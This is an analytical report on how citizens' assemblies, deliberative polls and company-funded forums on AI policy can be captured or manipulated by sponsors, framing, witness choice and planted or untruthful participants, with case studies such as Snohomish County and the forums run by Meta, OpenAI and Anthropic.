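# Capture and manipulation of public deliberation on AI policy

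## How the public is consulted on AI, and what counts as capture

Governments, companies and campaign groups increasingly ask the public how society should use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Besides ordinary opinion polls, their main methods are citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and open consultations. Backers can present the result of any of these as the public's considered view, which attracts people who want a particular result. Capture means that an interested party, usually a firm but sometimes a government or a campaign group, gains steady control over such a process or its result, whether or not it breaks any rule. Manipulation means a deliberate, concealed act that distorts who takes part, what they hear or how others report their views.

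### Three ways of asking

An organiser picks the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery, usually with quotas for age, sex, region and similar features, so that the group roughly mirrors the population. The lottery is called sortition, and a group formed this way to learn about an issue, discuss it and report is called a mini-public. An assembly meets over several days and votes on recommendations. Most have 40 to 150 members, though Wichowsky (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies*, puts the lower end at 30. The method has spread fastest since about 2010. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes assemblies, cites an OECD count of 733 assemblies and similar processes between 1986 and October 2023.

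A deliberative poll also starts from a random sample, but it measures how participants' answers change after deliberation. Organisers survey the sample, give it briefing material and time for small-group discussion, and then ask the same questions again. Participants do not draft recommendations and cannot rewrite the questions, so whoever writes the questionnaire has a good deal of power. Technology companies have used this method. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes the online forum that Meta ran in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, this time on generative AI, each with over 1,000 participants.

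An open consultation is a call for written responses that anyone may answer, and a public hearing is the spoken equivalent. Neither draws a sample of the public, so the number of responses on one side is weak evidence of how common a view is. In the KNKX public radio report *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), Mackey Guenther, who used to collect residents' views for a city in Washington State, said that older, retired homeowners often dominate such exercises while younger working families stay away.

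### One assembly from start to finish

Snohomish County, Washington, a Seattle-area county with more than 870,000 residents, held an assembly in May and June 2026 on how the county government should use AI. Press coverage contains complaints about the process but no allegation of manipulation, so the assembly is a useful example of how much discretion an ordinary one involves.

Every process has a sponsor, the body that commissions or pays for it, and an organiser, often a contractor, that designs and runs it. In Snohomish County, different bodies commissioned and paid for the process. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, according to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that five foundations supplied money. The organiser was Civic Genius,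 a programme of the non-profit National Civic League. Civic Genius had been looking for places to try the method, and a university centre pointed it to two councilmembers, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, who suggested AI as the subject.

The National Civic League's public announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, described the task as considering how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". This wording assumed the county would use AI, and gave residents who opposed any use no obvious place to say so. One member, Hillary Moralez, told KNKX about arriving with the hope of stopping everything, but now understood that this was "completely not an option". The remark does not show whether the discussion or the question itself had ruled this out, which an auditor would want to know.

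To recruit members, Civic Genius posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without permanent addresses. A software tool named Panel then drew a representative sample from those who accepted, as the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains, and each member received $500 for about 40 hours. The organiser chooses the address lists and the features to balance. Barrett and Greene list age, gender, race, ethnicity and geography, but not attitude to AI. Civic Genius recruited 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. However, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a think tank's notice for a later event, gives the number who deliberated as 40.

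Witnesses are the experts, officials, advocates and company representatives who address the members. The Snohomish witnesses included university specialists in AI, a law professor, a former prime minister of Norway, a city councilmember who also works for Dell Technologies, and Al Hleileh, chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a public procurement company. No county employee spoke. Nehring had recommended sending IT staff, but the county executive kept staff away. A spokesperson said this was to protect the independence of the process. Members heard from people who work for technology businesses but not from the officials who use the tools. The executive's reason is respectable, but the decision excluded relevant testimony and was made outside both the council and the organiser.

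An interested party has more to gain from slanting a briefing on AI than one on many older subjects. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, told Barrett and Greene that people do not have "calcified views" of AI, and unsettled views are easier to change. Mead said that the members probably knew more about AI than the councilmembers who would vote on their proposals, and officials who know less than the members are badly placed to notice a slanted briefing.

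During discussion, discretion passes to the facilitators. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* that Snohomish County had eight, whose job included keeping members to the question. Jessica Rhodes, a member who worried about the environmental effects of data centres, called the facilitators "very dismissive" of that concern. Youngblood answered that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Yet the county has some control over data centres. In late June, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* that the council had paused their development for at least six months. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix.

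Whoever writes the role-play scenarios also influences what members picture when they vote. In one exercise, a member played a 911 caller trying to get help for a heart attack from an obtuse AI phone system. In Snohomish County, though, humans answer 911 calls, and an AI tool suggests what to ask. Hostility to AI calls was later one of the easiest points for members to agree on. KNKX reports no evidence that the exercise caused this, and many people already dislike automated calls.

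Members voted anonymously and could watch the count in real time. A proposal needed 80% to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. One proposal, that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of job, failed with 79%. With 29 people voting, 23 votes make 79% and 24 make 83%, so it fell one vote short. It still went into the final report, under the weaker label of "broad support". A 75% threshold would have made it a formal recommendation. When the margin is this thin, one plant (a participant who hides that an interested party placed or instructed them) could change the result.

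The sponsor decides what to do with the assembly's recommendations. The council had agreed beforehand to receive them and respond, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, and the assembly presented its report on 8 July 2026. Days later, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council had recognized the work, though this recognition is not binding. Mead told Sanford that any policy would get "churned and amended", but that filing the recommendations away would be a disappointment. An outside body, FIDE North America, took on evaluating the process, but it had also agreed to advise on the design, so it would partly be evaluating its own advice.

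### The push for assemblies on frontier AI

Snohomish County's question was about the software used in county offices. Calls for randomly chosen citizens to consider the most capable systems, usually known as frontier AI, go back at least to a Fortune article by Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), and Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several models for worldwide dialogue. Such calls multiplied in 2026. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* is the home page of a campaign to build community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* made a similar case to the Scottish and UK governments. In October, Frazier (2026) interviewed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, on the subject in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, and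 argued that polling can only partly settle what regulation people want.

Citizens' assemblies on AI are also becoming more common. Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the conclusions of a Swiss assembly from November 2025. In September 2026, 40 Utah residents discussed AI policy at a citizens' assembly; the headline of KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) quotes the advice "Learn from experts, not from lobbyists". Some supporters want assemblies to have a narrower role. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that they are well suited to setting values and later reviewing institutions, but poorly suited to technical diagnosis and emergency response.

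The most ambitious plan of 2026 is Landemore's, which would begin with a consultation through AI companies' chatbots, because only they reach a billion people quickly. Online deliberation between people would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one. In the first phase, the same company could recruit participants, interview them and summarise their answers. Landemore acknowledges the danger, noting that a draft from a single model would trace back entirely to the laboratory that built it, and wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

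### Telling advocacy from capture

Companies, unions and campaigners may try to persuade an assembly. A firm that sends a witness under its own name or files a signed response gives the public an argument to weigh, and sometimes information that nobody else has. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues similarly regard some industry participation in regulation as inevitable and desirable.

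Influence is illegitimate when it involves concealment, control or exclusion. An interested party conceals when it hides that it is speaking, paying or directing others. It controls when it can set the question, the witness list or the text of the report, and leaves the members to work within its choices. It excludes when it keeps out people or evidence that would have weakened its case. A practical test is whether the result, or its credibility, would change if members and the public knew who had done what.

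Barrett and Greene's article on Snohomish County quotes Hleileh at length praising the members, and a line at the end states that Hleileh's company, Civic Marketplace, supported the article and was a partner in writing it. Readers who see this line can discount the praise a little and keep the facts. Without it, the article would fail the test. Similarly, members could allow for the Dell witness's job if the organiser told them about it, but some might have listened differently if they had known only about the witness's elected office. The article also gives the number of foundations that paid but doesn't name them, so nobody can apply the test to them.

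The test is weaker against control that everyone can see. When a government openly publishes a narrow question, disclosure changes nothing because nothing was hidden. The result's credibility then depends on whether people who disliked it would accept it after seeing who made each choice. The test can also be misused, since an opponent can attack any result by naming an unpopular funder. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that stand to gain by making them. A serious accusation should name an act, the person or body responsible, and the stage at which the act could have made a difference.

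This approach differs from the usual one in the study of regulation, which defines capture by its outcome. Wei and colleagues, for example, define regulatory capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. That definition is hard to apply to an assembly, because sponsors convene assemblies partly to find out what the public interest requires. Even the experts in their study named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Auditors can judge a forum more reliably by examining who controlled the process.

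### What each party has at stake

AI developers and vendors have contracts and legal duties at stake. Snohomish County already used products from Oracle, Microsoft and Flock Safety when the assembly met, and members asked for regular audits, disclosure of AI use and legal recourse after data leaks. Suppliers would pay part of the cost of these measures. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that in national policy, companies want light regulation, profit, predictable rules and a good image.

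Governments want both information and endorsement from the public. Nehring spoke of learning what the public expects. A less scrupulous sponsor can use an assembly to make it look as if the public endorsed a decision that had already been made, a practice called citizenwashing. One Snohomish member, after reading the list of AI tools already in use, asked why the group was there at all. That is a fair question for any sponsor that made its main decisions before the first meeting.

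Campaign groups can claim public support when an assembly agrees with them, and those that promote assemblies need assemblies to look successful. Philanthropic funders decide which subjects are discussed, and their links to industry can be close. According to the biographical note on the 2023 article, Landemore had advised an OpenAI programme on public input and was doing work supported by Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative founded by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Sorota was a researcher at Schmidt Futures. The note disclosed these links, so readers could consider them when judging the article's argument.

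Contractors that run public participation depend on winning further commissions. The National Civic League's announcement ended by inviting other cities and counties to get in touch, and Youngblood praised the finished recommendations to Barrett and Greene as "pretty implementable", unlike, for example, a ban on all data centres. Nobody has shown that this preference shaped the Snohomish result. But an organiser that hopes to work for other councils benefits from recommendations that councils like, and a sponsor should expect this incentive whichever contractor it hires.

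### What research on industry influence has measured

Two studies have examined industry influence on AI policy in general. In the first, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently. Agenda-setting (influence over which issues and options policymakers consider) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the management of information reaching policymakers in 9. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none, whereas in the classic theory, established firms seek heavy rules that keep out competitors. Most did not think that industry had already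 captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The counts reflect what informed people believed in early 2024. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, and this may have raised the counts for the mechanisms in the table.

The second study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), is newer and harsher in tone. Birhane and colleagues built a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories from existing research and media reports. They then applied it by hand to 100 news articles, using 25 to check the taxonomy and 75 from Reuters to see which mechanisms recur. They marked 249 instances, about 2.5 per article. The most common categories were shaping public narratives and knowledge, and evading existing law or interpreting it contentiously. The justification that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent.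 Birhane and colleagues state that the work does not quantify how far capture occurs. A count of news stories could hardly do so, since journalists cannot report what an interested party has hidden from them.

Neither study measures capture of deliberative forums. Wei and colleagues list the public among the intermediaries through whom companies can reach policymakers, and a captured assembly would fit that category. Choosing an assembly's question is an obvious counterpart to agenda-setting, and choosing its witnesses is a counterpart to information management. These parallels suggest where an auditor might look first, but they don't show how often anyone manipulates an assembly, a poll or a consultation.

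## Who pays, who organises and who sets the question

A sponsor can determine much of the result before the organiser invites anyone. It chooses the subject, the wording, the available options, the dates and the organiser. Unless the contract prevents it, the sponsor also decides whether to publish the report. A sponsor that has fixed the options has less need to persuade or mislead anyone later.

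### Three questions for the same assembly

A hypothetical assembly of 100 people considers AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help. The members, witnesses and facilitators stay the same, and only the question changes.

- *Should companies build these systems at all?* Members can recommend a ban, a delay until the systems pass some test, a licence, or no restriction. They will struggle to recommend detail, such as what a safety test should measure or who pays for damage, because an organiser with three weekends will probably treat most of it as out of scope.
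- *How should companies build these systems responsibly?* Members can now write all that detail. They cannot recommend a ban, an open-ended pause or spending the money on a different kind of research, since each of these rejects the premise.
- *How can the country adopt these systems faster?* Members still cannot recommend a ban or a pause. They also lose compulsory waiting periods, liability rules that would make adoption dearer, and a right for workers or patients to refuse. Safety testing is in scope only as a way to win public confidence.

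The missing options can be popular. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Some of those people might change their minds after a weekend of briefings, but an assembly given the second or third question would never find out. Campaign groups can exclude the opposite view by asking how to stop companies building dangerous AI, which leaves members who would allow the systems with nothing to propose.

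A sponsor can also limit members to choosing from a fixed list. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 citizens who would select three constitutions (written principles for an AI system's behaviour) but would not draft any. Frontier AI laboratories would supply some of the candidate constitutions, and experts from government and industry would compile the training material. The council could reject a bad candidate but could not add a principle missing from all of them.

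A sponsor can fix these problems with little effort. It can ask members whether something should be done before asking how, let them vote to add a question, and have the organiser publish every proposal it rules out of scope, with the reason. It can also ask members to set limits instead of designing a policy. Xiyue suggests that an assembly could decide, before an emergency, the limits within which officials may act. Members could then forbid something without having to design an alternative.

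### Dates, contracts and the right to publish

The timing of a deliberation can rule out an option that the wording of its question allows. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops methods of public input, announced its part in a forum on AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, where it wrote that "deployment is happening right now, and decisions are de facto being made". People who deliberate on a product after its launch can scale it back, but they will find it much harder to stop it. A sponsor that sets no date for responding has a different advantage, because it can adopt the findings it likes whenever they become useful.

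A sponsor's right to withhold a report matters most when it commissions several. If a company pays for four forums and publishes only the one that went well, the public will get a false picture even if that report is accurate. Medical researchers faced the same problem with unpublished drug trials and responded by registering trials in advance. The equivalent for forums is a contract, published before recruitment starts, that requires the organiser to release the questionnaire, full results and anonymised data by a fixed date, whatever they contain.

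### The forums AI companies have paid for

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta has run the longest series and keeps a public list of its forums, which it last updated in June 2026.

| Company and forum | Question | Participants | Publisher | What the company reports changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
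| Meta, 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality | More than 6,300 in 32 countries | Stanford | "Mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds |
| Meta, 2023 | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Stanford | User notifications, its approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default |
| Meta, 2024 | How personal and proactive should AI agents be, and how should they interact with users? | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | Stanford | No specific change |
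| Six companies, including Meta, 2025 | How should AI agents be used, and where do users see most value? | 503 in India and the US | Stanford | No specific change on Meta's page |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | How could a company collect public input on AI? | Ten funded teams, each with its own method | OpenAI and the teams | A new team to collect public input |
| OpenAI, 2025 | How should its models behave? | Over 1,000 worldwide | OpenAI | Some edits to its rules for models |
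| Anthropic, 2023 | What principles should a chatbot follow? | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and its partner | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |

The count of 887 for 2024 is lower than the figure of over 1,000 that Landemore gives for the same event.

#### Meta

The fullest record is for 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta chose the four countries, all with many Meta users. The agenda had 38 proposals under 12 questions, and every question concerned how a chatbot should behave: whether it should identify itself, which sources it should draw on, whether it should remember past conversations, and how human it should seem. None covered whether Meta should put chatbots into its apps or who should be responsible for the harm they do.

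Within those limits, the work was careful. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material, and a control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by between 4 and 9 percentage points. This was a welcome side effect for a company that was then launching chatbots. But agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

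Meta says it picks topics that are significant, difficult and broad, but it tends to word its questions in a way that takes the product for granted. At a November 2025 forum on wearable devices, it asked 550 people in India and the United States how expectations of privacy would evolve "as Wearables become more ubiquitous". It also asked them who should decide the rules for the technology, a much more open question that a company bent on avoiding regulation could easily have dropped.

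It is harder to judge whether Meta acted on the results. Anyone can check that mute assist, a named feature, exists. For 2023, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum "guided" or "informed" several decisions, but nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done without the forum. It also reports overwhelming agreement that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. That support is conditional, so an auditor should ask whether the product's users do know, as well as whether the public liked the idea.

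Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants in the 2024 forum favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. The list of findings in Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* omits this preference but includes support for personalised and culturally tailored agents. The omission may have been tactful or accidental. Readers can spot it only because Stanford published separately, which is a good argument for never leaving publication to the sponsor alone.

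A well-run forum can still have little influence on the most important decisions. Meta continued to make rules internally, and in August 2025 Reuters reported that its guidelines had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage. Yet the 2023 forum had discussed romantic relationships with chatbots, and Meta says that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its strategy. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, treated the episode as a reminder of how often a small group makes such rules behind closed doors.

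#### The industry-wide forum

Stanford next brought together Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, with DoorDash and Microsoft joining later. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* openly states that the forum would "improve product market fit", build trust with users and support industry standards. It names the companies but not what each contributed. It also promised in advance to publish the findings, which is better than deciding afterwards whether to do so.

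Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* explains that non-profits and academics vetted the briefing material, and that some of them also served as expert panellists. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve each final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* repeats these findings. Siu said that more companies would join another forum in 2026.

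A month before the industry forum, the same organiser held a poll that asked what the law should require of AI companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* put the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law to 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado. Both events used the same method, so the forum's narrower agenda came from its purpose and partners, not from any limit on what lay people can discuss.

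#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams $100,000 each to build prototypes for collecting public views. In January 2024, the company announced a Collective Alignment team to gather such views and act on them, Silicon Republic reported. OpenAI later ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which it described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave.

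A larger exercise, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), compared the views of over 1,000 people with the Model Spec and found that they largely agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI reported making some changes to the Spec and deferred or rejected other suggestions. But it released the dataset, so outsiders can look for any disagreements the company played down. OpenAI was still promising to invest in this kind of feedback in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026).

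Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own deliberative method, argues that OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy when it should have asked how to develop those systems democratically. The institute compares the programme to market research, since participants could only advise and the company kept control of release decisions. That comparison is fair for a survey on how a chatbot should answer, but less so for the grants, which produced methods that other bodies could use.

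#### Anthropic

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. According to Landemore, the model's outputs were less biased in some areas than those of the model trained on Anthropic's own principles. This is the only company exercise with a measured effect on a model. Anthropic later adopted only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024.

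The Odyssean Institute points out that such a constitution guides only part of a model's training and that the company decided the rest. Some of the public's principles, such as "AI should be more convenient", were also too vague to use, and the institute blames the organisers for giving participants too little context.

Anthropic has since consulted many more people but asked much less of them. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution that a small internal team had written with input from outside experts and Claude. Landemore notes that the public had no part in it.

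### Texas, Toronto and the Food Standards Agency

A sponsor with money at stake doesn't always spoil a forum. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies paid for deliberative polls of their customers on how to meet future demand, with coal, gas, renewable power and conservation among the options. State rules required the companies to consult customers. An advisory group of consumer advocates, environmental groups, large customers and others vetted the briefing material, and state utility commissioners came to answer questions. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84% on average across the eight polls, according to an account that the National Renewable Energy Laboratory published in 2003. According to the same account, which some of the organisers helped to write, the polls encouraged large investments in wind power.

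AI companies can copy the advisory group right away, but not the regulation that surrounded it. The Texas companies answered to a regulator that had ordered the consultation and would rule on their plans, and they could recover approved costs through customers' bills. Following the public's advice was therefore fairly cheap for them. An AI developer that accepted a delay because an assembly asked for one could lose customers to a rival, and no regulator would let it recover the lost income.

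In Toronto, a residents' panel was given too narrow a question. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, paid for the planning of a sensor-filled district on the waterfront, in partnership with a public agency, Waterfront Toronto. In 2018 the project convened 36 randomly chosen residents to advise on the plans. They could suggest improvements, but their task did not include considering whether the company should have the job at all. Waterfront Toronto, which unlike the residents could reject the scheme, won larger concessions. In October 2019 it made the company shrink the scheme and give up its proposed data trust. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

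Governments can lose trust just as fast. In 2009 ministers asked the UK Food Standards Agency to run a public dialogue on genetically modified (GM) food, with a budget of about £500,000 and an independent steering group. Two members of the steering group resigned in 2010. Helen Wallace of the campaign group GeneWatch called the exercise publicity for the GM industry, and pointed to emails between the agency and an industry lobby group about a separate report. Brian Wynne, the group's vice-chair and a scholar of public engagement with science, objected to the agency's attitude to GM food. A new government stopped the dialogue that September.

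Although the agency had no commercial interest in selling seeds and its critics had their own commitments, it had invited people with opposed views onto the steering group without convincing them that they could change the exercise. An AI ministry that has already promised to lead the world in adoption would start with the same problem. Before public work begins, a sponsor should get the advisory group's written agreement to the question and publish any dissent. A resignation at that stage gives the sponsor useful information and does much less damage than one halfway through.

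### Should a forum take company money?

There is a strong practical case for company funding. Meta and OpenAI paid for work on AI chatbots that few governments were willing to fund in 2023, and they can put a finding into a product without waiting for a law. Siu argues that even well-meaning companies miss things when they work alone, and that internal teams discover questions they had not thought of when they hear outside views. Although Siu's lab runs voluntary experiments, Siu also says they are not enough.

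The case against company sponsorship is that the company decides what is open to discussion and usually excludes the questions with the most money at stake. The exercises in the table dealt overwhelmingly with how AI should behave or how to collect views about it. None of the sponsors asked the public whether to build their next model. Better samples and balanced briefings don't solve this problem. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that the 2024 Meta forum had a control group of 1,033, which helps to show whether deliberation changed opinions on the questions asked but provides no evidence about the questions left out.

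Company funding suits product questions that the company has the power to settle, provided an outside body publishes the results, but it is poorly suited to questions about regulation. Officials should not treat a finding that people like personalised agents as evidence that people want light rules for the firms that make them.

### What organisers, governments and advocates stand to gain

The incentive to win repeat business is stronger in AI than in local government, because AI has few large customers. After running Meta's first pilots, the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, said it was "encouraged by the results" and had "only just begun a longer journey". It then worked on the 2023 forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists a forum held with Meta every year from 2022 to 2025, and Meta staff have joined the lab in research on using AI to scale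 up deliberation. Meta also supports the outside researchers who evaluate data from its forums.

An organiser can win repeat work for legitimate reasons, since experience improves a forum and few teams can run one in five countries at once. There is no evidence that either organiser softened a result. It is more likely that an organiser would accept a narrow question because arguing hard against it might lose them the next contract. A buyer or an auditor can ask to see questions that an organiser has refused, or a published result that embarrassed a client. An organiser with many clients will find it easier to provide such an example.

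Governments that have already chosen a direction are no more neutral. Austin quotes a US Federal Trade Commission official on superintelligence: "We need to win this SI race absolutely". A ministry with that outlook would be tempted to ask the third of the imaginary questions above. Critics have accused two EU technology panels, one on virtual worlds and one on AI, of similar framing in favour of existing policy.

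Advocates and their funders have preferences too. Fathom, a non-profit that convenes discussions on AI, states in *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) that it relies on philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier laboratories. This removes one obvious conflict of interest, but the philanthropists' own views about AI still need to be disclosed. Critics also have something to promote. The Odyssean Institute ended its attack on company exercises by announcing plans to run its own process in 2026.

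### Ways to separate the payer from the question

A pooled fund is the easiest remedy to set up. If ten companies contribute, no single firm can threaten to cancel. But pooling only offsets the interests on which companies compete, and the six companies in the industry-wide forum all had reason to want people to use agents. Austin makes a similar complaint about a safety standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are building with their own money. The companies model it on the US financial industry's self-regulator, which Austin argues works because a public regulator oversees it. A pooled fund needs that kind of outside authority, or at least funders who want different answers, such as unions, insurers and consumer groups.

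An independent commissioning body is a stronger safeguard because the funders no longer set the question. Companies or taxpayers would fund it for several years at a time, and a separate board would choose subjects, hire organisers and own the results. Its funding could still be cut. The Danish parliament created the Danish Board of Technology in the 1980s, and the board became known for its citizens' conferences on new technology. It lost its state funding around the end of 2011 and had to continue as a private foundation. An endowment or a levy fixed in law would be harder to cut after an unwelcome result.

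Citizens can also choose the subject themselves. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens drawn by lot has set the topics for separate assemblies in the German-speaking part of Belgium. The council can hear from lobbyists, but its members change and none of them sells the product under discussion. Scale is the harder problem for AI, because a regional council can ask about schools or local services but has little power over a frontier laboratory abroad.

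In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier laboratories and national governments. They compare the AI race to the "stag hunt" in game theory, where hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each settle for a smaller meal by catching a hare alone. Each hunter will choose the hare if the others seem likely to do the same. Similarly, rival laboratories, like Washington and Beijing, would prefer a shared slowdown, but each fears being the only one to slow. Players in such a game need assurance that the others will cooperate more than they need force.

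Assurance in turn requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Laboratories have begun to admit outside evaluators, but Landemore and Tang argue that such evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, still less a rival government, if the laboratories engage them and define the thresholds they apply. This is a good extension of the argument against sponsor-set questions to the international level, but it holds only if the race is a stag hunt. A government that would rather win than share a slowdown will not change course on the advice of an assembly, even a trustworthy one.

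The proposal also has to pass the tests that company forums fail. The essay's subtitle presents the assembly as something that could slow AI development, which suggests a preferred answer before any members have been drawn by lot. A fair version would let members recommend going faster. An assembly that refuses money from both laboratories and national governments must turn to foundations, some of them built on technology fortunes, or to international bodies that governments fund. Tang is a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, which has worked on forums with Anthropic and with the Stanford group of companies; the essay discloses the post. Independence at this scale will probably require many funders, none large enough to influence the assembly, and a question that none of them wrote.

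## Drawing the panel by lot, and how a lottery can be gamed

An interested party that cannot influence the funding or the question may still try to get its own people onto the panel. Sortition makes this difficult, but most of the protection comes from the random invitation, and the organiser can later lose that protection without noticing.

### From the invitation to the panel

Most organisers select members in two stages, as Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*. As in Snohomish County, they invite people at random, and software then draws the panel from the pool of those who accept. People in the pool report the features that the quotas cover, which sometimes include their opinion on the subject. A quota might require between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

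The software is needed because the pool of volunteers rarely resembles the population. Graduates, for example, accept invitations more often than other people. A simple draw would tend to reproduce that skew in the panel, so the software has to give volunteers from underrepresented groups better odds. In the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined, the pools ranged from 70 to 1,727 people and the panels from 20 to 170.

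Random invitation does the most to keep plants off the panel. Suppose an organiser invites 20,000 of a country's 50 million households, or one in 2,500, and a firm has 5,000 households willing to accept and do as it asks. On average, two of the firm's households will be invited. If 5% of all invited households accept, the pool will have about 1,000 people, and the firm can expect an average of 0.2 seats on a panel of 100.

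Now suppose the organiser advertises for volunteers instead, and 1,000 come forward, of whom 200 are the firm's. A draw from this pool gives the firm an expected 20 seats, a hundred times as many. The final lottery is just as random in both cases, but in the open call the firm's people could put themselves forward. (Open meetings lack even the lottery, and have to cope with hired attendees and automated participants as well.)

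The protection is weaker in a small place. A county of 300,000 households that posts 15,000 invitations reaches one household in 20, so a local employer with 500 willing households can expect 25 invitations. If 3% of the other households accept, the employer's people will make up about 5% of the pool, or about two seats on a panel of 40. Two seats could decide a close vote, and in Snohomish County one proposal failed by a single vote. A town deciding whether to accept a data centre, with a developer promising jobs, is more exposed to this kind of manipulation than a national assembly on AI.

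Random invitation also fails if an interested party supplies the list. A company that recruits through its own chatbot, or from among its own users, decides who can enter the pool, and no later lottery can correct this. An auditor should check where the addresses came from and whether each person in the pool lives at one that received an invitation.

### What a volunteer gains by lying

Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie about themselves. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a panel of ten on climate policy. In the example, 20% of the population is less concerned about climate change and 80% is more concerned, so the organiser reserves two seats for the less concerned and eight for the more concerned. The organiser invites 1,000 households, and 100 people volunteer. Only four of them are less concerned, because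 people who care little about the climate seldom volunteer to discuss it.

A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly is one of 96 people competing for eight seats, and has about an 8% chance of getting one. If the same volunteer claims to be less concerned, the less concerned group grows to five people competing for two seats, and the volunteer's chance rises to 40%. The lie is easy to think of and nobody can disprove it. Flanigan and colleagues based the numbers in this example on a real panel.

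They define three measures of manipulability. Each describes the worst that a coalition of a given size could do if its members knew the whole pool and how the algorithm worked. The climate example gives a value for each when there is one liar:

- *Internal manipulability* is the largest increase in the chance of selection that the coalition can obtain for one of its members. Here it is 2/5 minus 8/96, or about 32 percentage points.
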